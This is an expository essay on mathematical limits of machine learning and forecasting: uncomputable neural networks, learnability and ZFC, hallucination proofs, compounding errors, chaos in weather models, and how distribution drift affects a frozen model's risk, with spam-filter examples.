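The full theorem holds for every whole number $K$ above 2. For each $K$ there is an infinite class of problems on which no program can train a network accurate to $K$ digits, and no randomised program can do so with a probability above one half. Accuracy to $K-1$ digits is possible on the same problems, but there is no limit to how much training data a program may need. For $K-2$ digits, one item of training data can be enough. These problems are well-conditioned by the standard measures, so the difficulty doesn't come from the usual cause, a calculation that magnifies small errors. Faster computers would not help, since the result holds even for hypothetical machines that could solve the halting problem, which no computer can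 solve.

Colbrook and colleagues also ran the experiment, training two kinds of network on 8,000 examples with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements. For the class with $K = 3$, the target was an error below 0.001, but the networks' errors were about 0.003 and 0.0026. Neither error changed when the accuracy of the input was improved from one part in a thousand to one part in a billion.

How much this matters depends on $K$. A barrier at the first or second digit would ruin a picture, but nobody would notice one at the tenth. The theorem guarantees that there are problems with a barrier at each level from the third digit up, but not that any particular scanner has one. Because $n$ counts digits of precision, not time, a program that fails on these problems would fail from the start rather than degrade into failure.

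### When a program can find them

In the example with two unknowns, a single measurement cannot distinguish $(1, 0)$ from $(0, 1)$, although both are sparse. Colbrook and colleagues found that the barrier disappears if the scanner's matrix rules this out. Their condition, a version of the *robust null space property*, implies that for some constant $C$

$$\|x - x'\|_2 \le C\,\|A(x - x')\|_2$$

for any two pictures $x$ and $x'$ with the right pattern of sparsity. Two such pictures that differ a lot must therefore produce noticeably different measurements. When the condition holds, there is a program that builds a suitable network, which Colbrook and colleagues call a FIRENET. With a number of layers proportional to $n$, its error is at most a constant times $\delta + e^{-n}$, where $\delta$ covers the noise and any departure from sparsity. Raising $n$ by ten shrinks the second term by a factor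 of about 22,000. They also proved that a suitable random choice of measurements, of a kind used in MRI, meets the condition with high probability. Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, a set of slides, shows pictures that a FIRENET reconstructed from 15% of the measurements with 2% noise.

Without some such condition, accuracy causes instability. Suppose a healthy brain and the same brain with a small lesion produce almost the same measurements, and a network reconstructs both correctly. A tiny change in the measurements then turns one picture into the other. This is true of any reconstruction method, with or without AI. Colbrook and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off by training two copies of a common type of network. The copy trained on noisy measurements withstood disturbances but washed out a small line of text added to the picture, while the copy trained without noise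 kept the text but was unstable. AUTOMAP, an MRI network that its developers had advertised as resistant to noise, produced badly deformed images after small disturbances. Adding a few FIRENET layers to the end of it fixed this.

The University of Cambridge, where Colbrook and Hansen work, announced the result as a consequence of a "century-old mathematical paradox". The announcement also reported the researchers' view that not all AI is inherently flawed, and it did not mention stability declining over time. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) contains a similar result for classifiers. On many simple problems, training networks of one fixed architecture yields networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist.

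### What a tester can find out

In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024), Luo and Barber proved a limit on testing an algorithm's accuracy by running it and looking at the results. It is the counterpart of their limit on testing stability, and it applies to learning rules, not to the predictors they return.

Suppose a tester wants to show that an error rate is below 10% and accepts a 5% risk of passing something worse. For one trained predictor, 29 fresh examples without a mistake are enough, because a predictor that errs 10% of the time gets through 29 examples with a probability of only $0.9^{29}$, or 4.7%. To certify the learning rule, the tester has to know how it does on average over training samples. If the rule trains on $n$ examples and the tester has $N$, then even a rule that never errs passes with a probability of at most about

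$$\frac{0.05}{0.9^{N/n}}.$$

This reaches 1 only when $N$ is roughly 29 times $n$. The tester thus needs 29 examples in one case and 29 training samples in the other. Luo and Barber assumed infinitely many possible data points, a loss with an upper limit, and a test that must be valid for every algorithm and distribution. If the loss has no upper limit, no test does better than guessing. Assuming the algorithm is stable doesn't help unless it is so stable that all its predictors have nearly the same risk.

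All the examples again come from one distribution, so 29 examples from this year certify the predictor only for data like this year's.

An algorithm designed to be stable doesn't need to be tested for stability. In *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, Barber and Samworth (2026) studied algorithms that average their output over many altered versions of the data, and proved a stability guarantee that holds for any underlying algorithm. The best-known method is *bagging*, which trains many predictors on random subsets of the sample and averages their outputs. If each subset contains a tenth of the examples, any one example affects only a tenth of the predictors. When outputs lie between 0 and 1, removing that example can move the average by at most 0.1, however erratic the individual predictors are. The drawback is that each predictor learns from less data.

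### A question that the axioms leave open

*Learnability Can Be Undecidable* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for one learning problem, the standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, neither prove nor disprove that a successful learning rule exists. Moran and Yehudayoff, who later proved the 2023 theorem with a third author, also contributed to this paper. The University of Waterloo announced that the question of whether an algorithm can extract a pattern from limited data is "mathematically unsolvable", which makes the result sound much broader than it is.

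Ben-David and colleagues illustrate the problem with a website that wants to show the advert whose target audience visits most often, but has only a sample of visitors. In the version used in the impossibility proof, each visitor is a real number between 0 and 1, and the possible audiences are all the finite sets of such numbers. The learner has to name a finite set that captures nearly all of the visits.

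With whole numbers this would be easy. The learner names every number up to the largest in the sample. The next visitor exceeds all $m$ earlier ones with a probability of at most $1/(m+1)$, so with 99 visitors the set misses at most 1% of visits on average. This method fails with real numbers because infinitely many lie below the largest, so the set would not be finite. *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the same work, showed that whether another method works depends on how large the infinity of real numbers is. If the *continuum hypothesis* is true, meaning that no infinity lies between those of the whole numbers and the reals, a method based on pairs of visitors misses at most $2/(m+1)$ of visits on average. But the axioms also allow the reals to be so numerous that every method fails. Gödel and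 the mathematician Paul Cohen had shown that the continuum hypothesis cannot be proved or disproved from the axioms.

A "learner" here is any function from samples to sets, including functions that no computer could carry out. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, therefore calls the result "independent" and reserves "undecidable" for questions that no machine can answer in finite time. On a mailing list for logicians, JS, in *Learnability*, objected that the learner's output contains an infinite amount of information, since a single real number can have infinitely many digits. This objection seems right in practice. Computers store numbers with finitely many digits, which reduces the problem to one about whole numbers, where the easy method works. The 2017 preprint also says that the case may not arise in practical applications.

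Newer examples have the same limitation. In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) studied learners that see only positive examples, such as confirmed cases of a disease. For one class with a VC dimension of two, a randomised learner provably succeeds, but ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, does not settle whether a deterministic learner, which makes no random choices, can. The class needs an enormous infinite domain. On any domain whose elements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, whether a deterministic learner exists depends on three ordinary conditions on the class. None of this work involves a second distribution or a later date.

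### Gödel and Heisenberg

Myers ends his argument by saying that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and Gödel's incompleteness theorems "rule out any probability of crystal ball-clear predictions."

Gödel's first theorem covers formal systems, which are sets of axioms with rules of proof that a machine could check. If such a system is consistent and includes ordinary arithmetic, some statement in its language can be neither proved nor disproved within it. The second theorem adds that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Both theorems concern proofs about numbers, and a forecaster can predict an election result without proving anything of that kind. Colbrook and colleagues explicitly build on Gödel's ideas to establish limits on machine learning, but this required a separate proof about a particular kind of problem.

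Heisenberg's principle puts a lower limit on the product of two uncertainties, those of a particle's position and momentum:

$$\Delta x \, \Delta p \ge \frac{\hbar}{2}.$$

The constant $\hbar$ is about $10^{-34}$ joule-seconds. If we know the position of a one-gram object to within a nanometre, the smallest possible uncertainty in its speed would add about the width of a proton to the uncertainty in its position over a year. Chaotic systems can magnify tiny uncertainties, but that doesn't follow from Heisenberg's inequality and requires a separate argument about chaos.

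Even if both appeals succeeded, they would show only that perfect prediction is impossible. Forecasters already accept this when they give a 30% chance of rain. Such a limit would also apply equally to new and old models.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Chatbots sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which people call *hallucination*. In January 2024, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli published a proof that hallucination is inevitable. They define it as a language model's failure to reproduce exactly the output of a computable function, meaning any function that some program can calculate. *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs*, an essay from Web Directions, a company that runs conferences for web professionals, examines the proof and its reception.

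The proof uses *diagonalisation*, a technique that goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor. It puts all the models in a numbered list, then defines a function that differs from model 1 on input 1, from model 2 on input 2, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets this function wrong somewhere. But the proof guarantees only one mistake per model. Model 1,000,000 is wrong on input 1,000,000 and might be right on every other input.

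Web Directions objects that a pocket calculator hallucinates by the same definition, and that Xu and colleagues exempted models that receive information about the right answers from outside their training examples. It also cites a 2025 paper by Suzuki and colleagues, whose title says that hallucinations are inevitable but "can be made statistically negligible". Errors can be both inevitable and rare because 99.99% of users' questions fall within some maximum length. There are finitely many texts up to that length, so for questions with a fixed answer, a table of correct answers exists, and a model that contained it would err on at most 0.01% of them. As the MRI example showed, the existence of such a table doesn't mean that anyone can compute it. The inevitability theorem is compatible with any frequency of hallucination from negligible to terrible, so the actual frequency has to be measured.

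Another proof in the essay concerns computing time. Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka argued that a language model's computation per word grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length. A task whose required computation grows with the cube of the length must eventually exceed what the model can do, because doubling the length multiplies the model's computation by four and the task's by eight. This conclusion applies to a model on its own, but the essay points out that systems in use can write out intermediate steps, run code and call other programs. The limit depends on the length of the task and applies equally to new and old models.

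### Do errors compound?

Myers's assumption that errors double at every step is inconsistent with his own figures, since after 14 doublings his 100 million errors would outnumber the trillion word combinations. Most of these errors are also unconnected, since a wrong answer in one conversation isn't an input to someone else's.

A better version of the argument applies to long tasks, in which each step builds on the last. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the result, then all $k$ steps succeed with probability $p^k$. For $p = 0.99$ and 100 steps, this is about 0.37. If the system catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the probability of success rises to about 0.90.

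Repair only delays the problem, because at 1,000 steps the figure is back to 0.37. Keeping it at 0.90 would then require catching 99 errors in 100. Whether that is feasible depends on the task. Web Directions lists checks that don't rely on the model's own judgement, including unit tests for software, proof checkers for mathematics and the rules of a game such as Go. No such check exists for an essay on history, and a second model that checks the first may share its mistakes.

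Independence is also doubtful. Suppose half of all tasks never fail and the other half have a failure rate of 2% per step. The average failure rate is still 1%, but 57% of 100-step tasks now succeed instead of 37%, because the failures are concentrated in the hard ones. A failure rate that rises during the task can instead lower the success rate. If it climbs steadily from 1% to 3% as the work gets longer and more confusing, only about 13% of tasks succeed. Extrapolating from the failure rate on short tasks is therefore a poor way to predict performance on long ones, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

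The exponent $k$ counts steps within one task. If a frozen model has a 37% chance of completing a particular 100-step task today, it will have the same chance in five years, provided its tools and surroundings stay the same.

| Result or argument | What it establishes | Does this imply decline with time? |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that no program can compute | For some reconstruction problems, no program reaches a given accuracy | No; only the precision of the input varies |
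| Limits on black-box tests | Certifying a learning rule can take many training samples' worth of data | No; all data come from one distribution |
| Learnability independent of the axioms | For some infinite domains, ZFC does not settle whether a learner exists | No; the size of the domain matters |
| Gödel's theorems | Some statements of arithmetic have no proof or disproof in a given system | No; they do not concern forecasts |
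| Heisenberg's principle | A particle's position and momentum cannot both be sharp | No; it does not concern a model's age |
| Inevitable hallucination | Every model errs on some input | No; the frequency of errors is left open |
| Compounding errors | Long chains of steps often fail if errors go unrepaired | No; the length of the task matters |

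## Mathematical limits on forecasting the future

Some theorems about prediction include time, but in most of them it is *lead time*, which is how far ahead a forecast is made. This differs from *model age*, which is how long ago a model's training data ended. If a weather model trained on data up to 2015 produces a forecast on 1 March 2020 for 11 March, the lead time is ten days and the model age is more than four years. Chaos limits lead time but has no bearing on model age.

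### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a *chaotic* system, small differences in the starting state grow roughly exponentially. If a forecaster's measurement of the starting state is off by $\delta_0$, the error after a time $t$ is about

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t},$$

where the growth rate $\lambda$ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. A forecast is useful until its error exceeds some tolerance $\Delta$, which happens at the horizon

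$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

Suppose errors double every two days, so that $\lambda$ is about 0.35 per day, and the initial error is 1% of the tolerance. The horizon is then about 13.3 days. Measuring the starting state ten times as accurately adds only 6.6 days. A useful forecast at 35 days would need an initial error of no more than about 1/185,000 of the tolerance.

The formula holds only while errors are small. The error stops growing once the forecast differs from the real weather as much as two random days of the same season differ. By then, the forecast is no more useful than the seasonal average.

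The atmosphere may be harder to predict than the formula implies. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features grow much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the larger scales. Under simple exponential growth, every tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the measurements extends the forecast by the same number of days. If Lorenz was right, each improvement adds less than the one before. For example, if the first added four days and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would always be less than eight days.

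Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the limit of about two weeks on daily weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, though people often credit it to Lorenz. Charney and colleagues extrapolated the limit from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Later simulations put it at about 15 to 17 days outside the tropics.

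### What machine-learned weather models show

A machine-learned weather model is a neural network that predicts the atmosphere's state some hours ahead from its current state. For longer forecasts, it takes its own output as the next input. Vonich and Hakim used one such model, GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. They ran it from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each forecast with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. For 61 of the starting times, they adjusted the starting state to fit 32 days of weather. Forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns then stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, a correlation of at least 0.6 between forecast and actual departures from the seasonal norm.

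The adjustments depended on weather that had not yet happened, so these were not real forecasts. A forecaster could apply the average adjustment in advance, but this reduced the error by only 1–2%.

Vonich and Hakim infer that the large-scale atmosphere is probably predictable for at least this long. Two findings support this. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, and on average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which other researchers had found too weak in the data. But a chaotic model is easy to steer, because small changes at the start have large effects later. Changes chosen with hindsight may therefore compensate for disturbances that nobody could have detected on the first day, or for GraphCast's flaws. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

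The models' sensitivity to small errors is also a poor guide to the atmosphere's. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that machine-learned models lack the butterfly effect, and attributed this to training data that leave out small, fast features. They tested the explanation on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had a Lyapunov exponent about an eighth of the true value, but it predicted the slow variables with about a seventh of the error of a network trained on the full data.

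Pangu-Weather behaved similarly. The version that advances the weather 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advances it one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days. Small errors grew much faster in the one-hour version, as they do in a physics-based model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the same cause, but the one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, so some of the difference may come from the model's own mistakes accumulating.

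In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) studied four models that produce a range of forecasts from one starting state. Over distances of thousands of kilometres, the forecasts drifted apart at a realistic rate. At about 400 km, the forecasts of one model, NeuralGCM, started with less than a tenth of the spread in a physics-based system, and their spread did not catch up. The study used a single starting date, so the results might differ in other weather.

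Forecasters still treat two weeks as the limit for single forecasts of daily weather. *Forget the 10-Day Forecast* (Lapointe, 2026) explains that beyond this limit they run many simulations to estimate how likely different outcomes are. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now does this with a machine-learned model for up to six weeks ahead. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) reports that the model matches the centre's physics-based system from the second week to the sixth. On 29 November 2026, its forecast for Christmas week favoured temperatures about 1 °C above normal across much of Europe. Such a forecast estimates the odds of a warmer week but does not predict the weather on Christmas Day itself. Much of the skill at this range comes from slow, large-scale patterns, such as a pulse of tropical storms that travels eastward over several weeks.

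Shorter-range forecasts also tend to gain lead time in small amounts. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), its WeatherNext model can give an extra day of warning. In the example where errors double every two days, gaining a day would require cutting the initial error by about 30%, though a better model can also gain that day without better measurements.

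### The same forecast five years later

Suppose a weather service uses a model for five years without updating it, and neither the climate nor the quality of the measurements changes in that time. Let $e(s,h)$ be the error of the forecast issued on day $s$ for day $s+h$. Because the climate is constant, any sequence of weather is as probable in the fifth year as in the first. The average of $e(s,h)$ over a year therefore depends on the lead time $h$ but not on the year.

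In the example above, the error passes the tolerance after 13 days, so a 20-day forecast is useless and a two-day forecast is good in both the model's first year and its fifth. The error grows within each forecast but does not carry over to the next, which starts from new measurements. Researchers who studied the ageing of prediction models in 2022 borrowed terms from chaos theory, but an error that grows exponentially with lead time need not grow with the model's age.

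Weather experiments can separate the difficulty of forecasting further ahead from the effects of a model's age. GraphCast's training data ended in 2015, so its two-day and 20-day forecasts for 2020 came from an equally old model. ECMWF trained its six-week model on data from 1979 to 2024, but left out 2007 to 2011 for testing. Because those years fall in the middle of the training period, ageing cannot explain the difficulty of forecasting them weeks ahead. Changes in the climate can still make an old model less accurate.

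### Learning how a system moves

Chaos limits forecasts even when the forecaster has a perfect model. A separate question is whether a program can learn a system's behaviour from data at all. One popular approach uses the *Koopman operator*, which turns any measurement of a system into the same measurement one step later. If $x$ is the system's state, $F$ the rule that gives the next state, and $g$ a measurement, then

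$$(\mathcal{K}g)(x) = g(F(x)).$$

Suppose the state is a positive number and the rule squares it, so that 3 becomes 9 and then 81. Squaring is nonlinear, but the logarithm of the state doubles at every step. The logarithm is therefore an *eigenfunction* of the Koopman operator, with *eigenvalue* 2. Eigenvalues describe how such measurements grow, fade or oscillate. The *spectrum* that researchers want to learn consists of all the eigenvalues, together with numbers that come arbitrarily close to behaving like eigenvalues. However, there are infinitely many possible measurements, so the operator resembles a matrix with infinitely many rows.

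A good approximate eigenfunction allows long-range forecasts. If one step multiplies a measurement by $\lambda$ (here an eigenvalue, not a Lyapunov exponent) with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the error after $n$ steps is at most about $n\varepsilon$, provided the operator does not magnify measurements. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is 0.1 after 100 steps. This is consistent with the exponential growth of errors in chaotic systems, because only special measurements can be forecast this way. For example, we can predict that next July will be warmer than next January, but not whether it will rain on a particular day in July.

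*Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) determines when a program can learn the spectrum from exact pairs of successive states. Two of its negative results concern continuous, reversible, area-preserving motions of a disk and smooth, reversible motions of a line segment. In both cases, for any sequence of programs that use more and more data, there is a system on which the answers do not converge to the correct spectrum. If the programs make random choices, their probability of success on the worst system is at most 50%.

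A simplified example shows why a finite sample can mislead. Suppose every point a program has sampled on a disk moves a third of a turn around the centre at each step. If the whole disk moves this way, every measurement repeats after three steps, and the spectrum consists of three numbers. But if a thin ring between the sampled points turns by an amount that varies gradually across the ring, the spectrum is an entire circle of numbers. A program that kept sampling more densely would eventually find this ring. Colbrook and colleagues construct harder systems, tailored to the programs, on which their answers never settle on the correct spectrum.

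They identify two causes. In the disk problem, long-run averages converge, but there is no universal rate of convergence, and a program cannot determine when it has enough data. In the line-segment problem, a program cannot reliably distinguish a system's temporary early behaviour from its long-run behaviour.

"More data" can also mean either more observations or more kinds of measurement, and the order in which they increase matters. Suppose the error were $N/M$, with $M$ observations and $N$ kinds of measurement. It would vanish if $M$ went to infinity before $N$ increased, but not if both grew at the same rate. In this toy case, setting $M = N^2$ would make the error vanish as $N$ grows. Colbrook and colleagues proved that no rule for choosing $M$ from $N$ works for every system, because some systems' averages settle much more slowly than others'. For continuous systems in general, a program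 needs three successive limits of this kind.

Extra knowledge about the system can make up for this. One limit is enough if the system preserves volume and the program knows in advance how far apart two nearby states can move in one step. Colbrook and colleagues' method then also gives error bounds. *Learning Ergodic Dynamical Systems from a Finite Trajectory* (2026) gives guarantees under a different condition, that the influence of the starting point fades at a geometric rate. A single record is then enough if it is sufficiently long, wherever it starts.

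Colbrook and colleagues applied their method to monthly satellite records of Arctic sea ice. It identified the average ice cover, the yearly cycle and a slowly fading pattern with a decay time of 233 months, or about 19 years. In tests on 2012 to 2020, at lead times of two to six months, it predicted which areas would have ice more accurately than a leading neural network and a leading physics-based model. Another experiment separated lead time from model age almost perfectly. The researchers trained a new model for each of 132 starting months, using data up to the month before, and forecast three years ahead. Each model was new when it made its forecasts, so any difference in error between the first month and the 36th was due to lead time.

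The University of Cambridge announced that the results could help explain why chatbots "can drift or hallucinate over time". "Time" here means the length of a chatbot's output, with each new word counting as one step. Colbrook and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, and their theorems are not about chatbots. The rule $F$ in those theorems never changes, so a program that fails to learn it has not become outdated.

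### Forecasting a stationary process

Another theorem concerns forecasters who never stop learning. A random series is *stationary* if its probabilities do not depend on the date, so that three wet days in a row are as likely next century as this year. It is *ergodic* if a single, sufficiently long record reveals all these probabilities. Endless tosses of one coin have both properties. If someone picks one of two differently biased coins at random and tosses it forever, the series is stationary but not ergodic, because the record contains no information about the other coin.

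Suppose a forecaster has seen all the values so far in a series of zeros and ones, and states the probability that the next value will be 1. The error is the difference between this forecast and the true probability given the same past values, which only someone who knew the process generating the series could calculate. For a fair coin, a forecast of 0.5 has no error, even though nobody can predict the tosses.

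Bailey in 1976 and Ryabko in 1988 showed that no forecasting procedure has error tending to zero for every stationary ergodic process. Bailey never published his proof, and Ryabko published only a sketch, so Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz gave a short proof in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* (1998). For every procedure, they construct such a process on which errors of at least 1/4 recur forever with probability at least 1/8.

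A walker moves on an endless ladder with rungs numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The walker always goes from rung 0 to rung 1, and from rung 1 to rung 2. From rung 2 and every rung above it, the walker either climbs one rung or falls back to rung 0, with equal probability. The forecaster sees only the current rung's label. Rungs 0 and 1 are labeled 0, and rungs 2, 4, 6 and so on are labeled 1. An adversary who knows the forecaster's procedure chooses the labels of rungs 3, 5, 7 and so on before the walk begins.

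Suppose the walk starts at rung 0 and reaches rung 10 for the first time. The forecaster can work out the walker's position but has never seen the label of rung 11. If that label is 1, the correct forecast is 0.5, since the walker has an even chance of climbing. If it is 0, the correct forecast is 0, because rung 0 is also labelled 0. The adversary has calculated whether the procedure's forecast at this moment is more likely to be at least 1/4 or below 1/4. If it is more likely to be at least 1/4, the adversary labels rung 11 with 0, and otherwise with 1. Either way, the more likely kind of forecast is wrong by at least 1/4. The walk starts at rung 0 with probability 1/4, and the procedure then gives the more likely kind of forecast with probability at least 1/2, so an error of this size has probability at least 1/8. The adversary does the same at every even rung, so the opportunities for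 error continue indefinitely.

They do become rarer. In the long run, the walker is on rung 20 about once in a million steps, so a million steps typically include first visits to about ten even rungs. Discovering the next label takes two visits on average, because the walker falls instead of climbing half the time. A forecaster who remembers the labels therefore lacks the relevant one for only about 20 of the first million forecasts. That number reaches 40 after about a trillion steps.

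The average error can tend to zero for every process of this kind. Morvai and Weiss (2011), in *Nonparametric sequential prediction for stationary processes*, constructed a single procedure for which

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}|\text{forecast}_i - \text{best possible forecast}_i| \to 0$$

with probability 1. It looks for earlier occurrences of the most recent pattern, using longer and longer patterns as the record grows, and averages the values that followed them. The procedure also works for series with unbounded values, provided that extreme values are rare enough. An average can tend to zero while large errors continue forever. If errors of 1/4 occur at steps 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, and all the other forecasts are perfect, the average error after a million steps is 0.0000025.

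The difficulty comes from having a new target every day. If the target is one fixed day and the forecaster receives older and older records from before it, the estimates can converge to the correct answer. Donald Ornstein proved this in 1978 for stationary series with finitely many possible values. Because the process is stationary, a forecaster can use the same method on day $n$ with $n$ days of records, and the probability of a large error on that day tends to zero as $n$ grows. This is compatible with Bailey and Ryabko's theorem, which concerns whether large errors ever stop, because they can keep recurring even as the probability of one on a given day tends to zero.

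The forecasts therefore tend to improve as the record grows, but occasional failures never entirely stop. Morvai and Weiss point out that the errors tend to zero if one ignores a set of times whose share of the total also tends to zero. They could not find a general way to recognise the remaining, reliable times in advance, so a forecaster may know that large errors are becoming rare without knowing whether today's forecast will have one.

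## What theory says when the data change after training

The processes that Bailey, Ryabko and Ornstein studied keep the same probabilities forever. In an inbox the probabilities change, as spammers find new tricks and people tire of newsletters they once wanted. To see what this does to a frozen model $f$, write $D_t$ for the distribution of the data at date $t$ and $\ell(f,z)$ for the model's loss on an example $z$. The model's risk at that date is

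$$R_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_t}[\ell(f,z)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average and the date matters only through $D_t$, because $f$ is frozen. If the distribution in ten years is the same as today's, the risk is the same too. This follows from the definition alone, and it rules out the strongest reading of Myers's claim, that a model must get worse merely because time passes.

The number of mistakes still varies by chance. A spam filter with a risk of 5% makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 emails on average, but anything from 36 to 64 is normal, so one bad week is not evidence that the filter is getting worse.

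The harm from drift depends on the model as well as the drift. Suppose one spam filter classifies emails by their wording and another by the sender's address. If spammers rewrite their messages but keep their addresses, the first filter may get much worse, while the second will classify the messages exactly as before.

### Drift in an inbox

Under *covariate shift*, the mix of emails changes but the correct label for each email does not. Suppose a filter misclassifies 2% of personal messages and 20% of newsletters, and newsletters make up a tenth of the mail. Its overall error is 3.8%. If newsletters grow to half of the mail, the overall error rises to 11%, although the error rate for each kind of message has not changed. If newsletters disappear, the error falls to 2%, so drift can also make an old model more accurate.

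For a spam filter, *label shift* is a change in the share of mail that is spam, while spam and legitimate mail each look the same as before. A filter that misses 10% of spam and blocks 1% of legitimate mail has an error rate of 5.5% when half of all mail is spam, and about 99% of the messages it blocks are spam. If spam falls to 1% of the mail, the error rate drops to 1.1%, but only 48% of the blocked messages are spam. If the filter attached a 99% probability of spam to every blocked message, it would have become more accurate but badly calibrated.

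Under *concept drift*, the correct label for the same email changes. Suppose a shop's newsletter makes up 5% of a user's mail, and the user starts to regard it as spam. A filter that correctly let the newsletter through before now misclassifies it, so its error rate rises by 5 percentage points. The incoming mail looks the same as before, so nobody can detect the change without new labels.

Concept drift can also raise the error of a filter that is still the best available. Suppose a mail provider uses one filter for all its customers, and the share who consider a newsletter spam rises from 10% to 40%. "Not spam" is still the better label, but it is now wrong for 40% of customers. Retraining would not help, because the new filter would give the newsletter the same label.

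Rahman and Tabassum (2026) point out in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* that all three kinds of drift can occur together. The three kinds also overlap. For example, when the share of spam rises, an ambiguous email becomes more likely to be spam, which changes the relation between input and label. The calculations here are the same whatever causes the drift, even if spammers changed their messages because the filter was blocking them.

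### How much a given drift can hurt

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(D_0, D_t) = \sup_A |D_0(A) - D_t(A)|.$$

Here $A$ can be any set of labelled emails. One such set contains all the emails that the filter misclassifies, and the probability of that set is the filter's risk. The risk therefore cannot change by more than the total variation distance:

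$$|R_t(f) - R_0(f)| \le \mathrm{TV}(D_0, D_t).$$

The distance a distribution moves over several months is at most the sum of the distances it moves each month. If it moves by no more than 0.5 percentage points a month, it moves by no more than 6 points in a year, so a filter that starts with a 5% error has an error of at most 11% a year later.

The 11% figure is an upper limit, which the error reaches only if, every month, the whole change consists of misclassified email replacing correctly classified email. If the drift is seasonal and reverses after six months, the error is back at 5% by the end of the year. The inequality is also consistent with the error falling to zero. The limit keeps rising because it assumes the worst case every month, and after 190 months it reaches 100% and no longer rules out any error rate.

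We can split the ceiling into a part for the inputs and a part for the labels, as *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) does in a version for trained predictors. The risk rises by at most the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, plus the share of old email whose correct label has changed. For the user who tired of the newsletter, the inputs are the same and the correct label has changed for 5% of the mail. The ceiling is then 5 percentage points, and the risk rises by exactly that much.

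In other cases the ceiling is useless. Every email carries a date, so none of this year's emails could have arrived last year, and the total variation distance between the two years' mail is 100%. Yet a filter that ignores the date might work as well as ever. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) objected more generally that total variation distance covers every possible set of inputs, including sets unrelated to any predictor's mistakes, and that nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample of an arbitrary distribution.

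Their alternative considers only differences that matter to predictors in the hypothesis class. They call the old distribution the source, $S$, and the new one the target, $T$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor $h$ in a class of VC dimension $d$ satisfies

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d}_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda.$$

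| Term | Meaning for the spam filter | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon_S(h)$ | Its error on old mail | Labelled old mail |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d}_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ | The largest difference between old and new mail in how often two filters from the class disagree | Unlabelled mail from both dates |
| The square root | An allowance for having only $m'$ emails from each date | None |
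| $\lambda$ | The old-mail error plus the new-mail error of the one filter for which this sum is smallest | Labelled mail from both dates |

The proof compares $h$ with the filter $h^*$ that has the smallest combined error. On new mail, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new mail exceeds their rate on old mail by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$. On old mail, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound, apart from the allowance for finite samples.

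One can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell old emails from new ones. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. It must be a classifier that marks the emails on which two of the filters disagree. If none of the filters uses the date, the classifier can't use it either, so the date line is no longer a problem.

The bound's main weakness is that nobody can calculate $\lambda$ without labels for the new mail. If a newsletter makes up 20% of both the old and the new mail and its correct label has flipped, every filter is wrong about it at one of the two dates. Then $\lambda$ is at least 20%, even if the old and new emails look identical and the divergence is zero. The allowance for finite samples is also large. With $d = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it adds 57 percentage points for 10,000 emails from each date and about 7 for a million. The bound is therefore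 more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting a filter's error next year.

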